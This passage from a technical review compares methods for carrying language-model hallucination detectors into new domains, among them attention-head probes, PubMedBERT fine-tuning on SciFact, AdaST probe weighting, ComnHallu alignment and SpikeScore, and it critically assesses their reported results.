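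The probes used the outputs of Llama-2-7B's attention heads at the last token. Liu and colleagues trained a small probe on each of the 1,024 heads, kept the one or two that worked best for each training dataset, and joined the outputs of all the selected heads. They then trained a final probe by logistic regression or with a simpler rule:

w = (average for right answers) − (average for wrong answers)

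The table gives average accuracy in percent on the eight held-out datasets, where guessing scores 50. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the whole language model to judge answers.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset (TruthfulQA) | 54.4 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 | 77.7 |
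| The 41, plus other datasets for the test task | 71.4 | 69.5 | 76.1 |
| All of these, plus the test dataset | 79.1 | 71.6 | 85.2 |

Accuracy on new tasks generally rose, and by a large amount, as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks to 14. Training on 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800. But the method also uses 100 validation examples from each training dataset to choose the attention heads, so it saves fewer labels than this comparison suggests.

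Training on varied tasks helped the fine-tuned model even more. It did worse than the probes when trained on a single task but clearly better when trained on many. A more flexible detector can learn more of a single dataset's peculiarities, so it probably gains more from data where those peculiarities don't hold.

These results are more encouraging than those of Azizian and colleagues, whose probes trained on six datasets still did poorly on a seventh. But in both studies, training on data from the test dataset helped a lot. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy by about 8 points, even when the training data already included similar datasets.

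Success on a held-out task also doesn't prove that the probe detects truth. For many of the text-writing datasets, people wrote the right answers and GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong ones. A probe could do well by detecting GPT-4-turbo's style, and adding more datasets made in the same way would strengthen this shortcut. Story Cloze is a better test because people wrote both the right and the wrong story endings. Probes trained on other tasks scored 71% and 73% on it, compared with 66% when Llama-2-7B judged the endings itself. Some of what the probes learned therefore seems to be general, though the advantage is modest.

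Adding one more training dataset may help very little. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained probes on two datasets and tested them on a third, using two language models and six datasets in total. In 12 comparisons, the two-dataset probe's AUROC was never more than 0.02 above that of the better single-dataset probe, and in five it was lower.

### A few hundred labels and a medical text encoder

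A developer who can label some examples from the new domain usually fine-tunes the detector on them. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* compares three ways to do this on SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts that support or contradict them. Contradicted claims count as hallucinated. There are 484 training examples and 106 test examples.

The detector trained on general text is a DeBERTa-v3 text encoder fine-tuned on HaluEval. PubMedBERT is a similar encoder pretrained on medical papers.

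| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval only | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact only | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

The detector trained only on HaluEval flagged nearly every claim as hallucinated. About 35% of the test claims are hallucinated, so flagging every claim gives an accuracy of 0.349 and an F1 of 0.517, which match the detector's scores in the table. Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the detector ranked claims no better than chance, as measured by AUROC.

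PubMedBERT's lead is large enough to be convincing despite the small test set. Its AUROC has a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.90. The other two detectors trained on SciFact differ by only 0.03, which is well within the margin of error. The paper ranks training on HaluEval and then SciFact above training on SciFact alone, but the evidence for that is weak.

The paper concludes that a network's pre-training text matters more than its fine-tuning data. But part of the gap may arise because DeBERTa needs more than 484 examples to learn the task in any subject. In another of the paper's experiments, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.01 on HaluEval after training on about 2,100 HaluEval examples, and needed about 5,300 to reach 0.70. Fine-tuning a general network that resembles PubMedBERT more closely would show how much of PubMedBERT's advantage comes from medical text and how much comes from needing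 fewer examples to learn.

### Adapting with 25 labeled questions

*Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaST, a method for developers who have very few labels from the new domain but already have probes that detect hallucinations in several others. AdaST trains a small probe on the new labels and combines its score with those of the existing probes.

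To train each probe, AdaST collects several answers to each question and subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. This removes much of what is specific to the question. AdaST then finds the main directions in which these differences vary and fits a logistic regression on only those directions, since fitting thousands of weights to so few questions would be unreliable.

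The combined score for a hidden state h is

f(h) = b + w₁ψ₁(h) + … + w_Sψ_S(h) + w_Tψ_T(h)

Here ψ₁ to ψ_S are the scores of the S existing probes, and ψ_T is the score of the new one. AdaST rescales each probe's scores to have the same average and spread on the new domain's labeled answers, so it doesn't matter if some probes usually give higher scores than others. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant b shifts all the combined scores by the same amount, which has the same effect as resetting the threshold.

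If AdaST chose the weights using the same examples the new probe was trained on, the probe would look too accurate and get too much weight. AdaST therefore divides the labeled questions into three parts, trains the new probe on two and uses it to score the third, and repeats this until every part has a score. It chooses the weights using these scores, then retrains the new probe on all the labeled questions.

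For example, the existing probes for two domains might have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and the new probe a weight of 0.3. If they score an answer at 1.2, 0.5 and −0.4, the combined score is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.12 = 0.58, plus b. A high score means that the answer is probably right. The new probe's negative score suggests the answer is wrong, but its weight is too small to offset the other two scores.

Li and colleagues tested AdaST on six question-answering datasets, treating each in turn as the new domain and the other five as old ones. With 25 labeled questions, AdaST's average AUROC over five language models was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the new probe alone. The advantage shrinks with more labels. On TriviaQA, it fell from 4.3 points with 25 questions to 2.0 with 100 and 0.1 with the full training set. AdaST with 25 questions scored 0.838 on TriviaQA, higher than the new probe alone with 100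 questions, which scored 0.823.

Azizian and colleagues found that a weighted combination of old probes did worse than a probe trained on the new task. This is consistent with AdaST, which also includes a probe for the new domain and helps mainly when that probe has little data.

The method uses only 25 questions but 375 labeled answers, because the models answered three wordings of each question five times. Labeling was easy because a program compared the answers with reference answers, but that would be harder for long answers or summaries. All six datasets also contain questions with known answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to a very different task.

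AdaST helps less when the probes use statistics about the model's attention instead of hidden states, raising the AUROC by only about 1.6 points on average. And because its weights can't be negative, it can only ignore an old probe that ranks the new answers backwards, even though reversing that probe's scores would make it useful.

Li and colleagues prove that a similar method for predicting numbers does at least as well as the new predictor alone, but the proof holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity, so it gives no guarantee for 25 questions.

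### Aligning hidden states without labels

A developer may have plenty of text from the new domain but no labels for it. *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this situation called ComnHallu, built for vision-language models, which can describe images. A hallucination here is an object that the model mentions but the image's reference description does not. The detector is a small neural network whose input is the model's hidden state just before it names an object.

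Hidden states from a new model or dataset may vary in different directions from those in the training data. ComnHallu tries to bring the two sets into line:

1. In each domain, it subtracts the average hidden state from every state and scales the results to the same length.
2. It finds the 64 perpendicular directions along which the states in each domain vary most. The matrix K_old contains these directions for the training domain, and K_new contains them for the new domain.
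3. It measures how the two sets of directions overlap, M = K_newᵀK_old, and uses the result to form a new set, K_aligned = K_new M.
4. It represents each training state as hᵀK_old and each new state as hᵀK_aligned. The detector trains on the first kind, which has labels, and then scores the second.

(The paper calls the training domain the "target" and the new domain the "source", which is the reverse of the usual terms.)

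With only one direction per domain, the method would multiply each new value by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The values would stay the same if the directions were identical, but would all become zero if they were perpendicular, leaving the detector unable to tell outputs apart. The alignment can remove differences unrelated to hallucination, but it can't create a shared signal. It also can't detect that a signal has reversed its meaning, because that requires labels.

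Before any transfer, the detector found about 20% of hallucinated objects while wrongly flagging 1% of real ones. About a tenth of the objects the model mentions are hallucinated, so roughly 70% of the detector's flags would be correct. Duan and colleagues then trained it on descriptions by one model, MiniGPT-4, and applied it to other models and images without changing the thresholds. The detector transferred poorly when it used the original hidden states, but it kept false alarms low when it used the aligned ones.

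Duan and colleagues also used the transferred detector to correct descriptions as the models wrote them. When it flagged an object, the system went back to an earlier word the model was unsure about and tried another. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.6% to 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 23.6% to 11.1% for mPLUG-Owl2. The detector was therefore useful on models it had not been trained on, but these results don't show how much of the benefit came from the alignment. The researchers did not test the method on text-only tasks such as summarization.

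### Using the generator's confidence

Some methods need no data from the new domain. Ha and Vo trained their probes on hidden states plus four or five numbers that measure the probability the model gave its answer and its uncertainty between alternatives. These measures may keep their meaning when the task changes.

The AUROC on new datasets rose in 32 of 36 tests. With Llama-2-7B, the AUROC of a probe trained on SQuAD rose from 0.67 to 0.78 on TriviaQA. This fits CH-Wang and colleagues' finding that flagging low-probability responses worked about as well as most of their transferred probes.

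The four failures involved Llama-2-7B and SWAG, a dataset about everyday situations. Ha and Vo suggest that probes sometimes give the added numbers too little weight, as one did when they trained it on SWAG. But in three of the four failures, the probe was trained on another dataset and tested on SWAG, so this can't be the whole explanation. The model's confidence may be a poor indicator of its accuracy on SWAG.

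### Asking follow-up questions

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, noticed that when a conversation continues, models tend to contradict themselves more after a wrong answer than after a right one. Their method, SpikeScore, has the model respond to 19 follow-up prompts after its original answer. SAPLMA, a small neural network probe trained on labeled answers from one old domain, then scores all 20 turns.

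If s₁ to s₂₀ are the hallucination scores for the turns, then

SpikeScore = max |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|, for k = 2 to 19

The formula finds the sharpest jump up and back, or down and back. For scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the largest value is at 0.9, where |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2. Scores that rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 give zero.

Two properties of the formula should help in a new domain. Adding the same amount to every turn's score doesn't change the result, so it doesn't matter if the probe's scores are generally higher there. Replacing every score s with 1 − s doesn't change the result either, because it only reverses the sign inside the absolute value. SpikeScore can therefore work even if the probe ranks the new domain's answers backwards, as long as the probe's scores still jump more after wrong answers.

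Deng and colleagues trained each probe on one of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The datasets cover general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six choices of training set. ICR Probe is another trained detector, which tracks how hidden states change between layers. Perplexity, in the last row, uses no labels and measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words.

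| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, original answer only | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| ICR Probe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| SpikeScore with perplexity | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The probe that did little better than guessing on single answers became useful when SpikeScore measured the jumps in its scores. In a separate test, SpikeScore used probes trained on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short passages, and reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85 on answers written with passages retrieved from RAGTruth.

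Deng and colleagues also prove that a wrong answer will have a higher SpikeScore than a right one at least 77.5% of the time if certain conditions hold, mainly that the average SpikeScore is more than twice as high for wrong answers. They observed these conditions on the same datasets they used for testing, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything for a new domain. Even in their tests with Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on three of the six datasets had average AUROCs slightly below 0.775, although those averages come from separate datasets and the proof concerns the pooled datasets.

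The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Checking 1,000 answers means generating another 19,000 replies, and the conversation to process gets longer with each turn. For two of the four models, this gave an AUROC at most 0.01 higher than ICR Probe's. Using fewer turns would take less computation, but accuracy usually kept rising until turn 15 or 20. After that it sometimes fell, because even conversations that begin with a right answer eventually go wrong.

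A developer who wants yes-or-no flags also has to choose a threshold for SpikeScore, and the AUROC results don't show whether one threshold works across domains. The method relies on the model becoming unstable after a mistake, but Darshan and colleagues found that some models repeat the same wrong answer. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer through 19 follow-up prompts would probably get a low SpikeScore.
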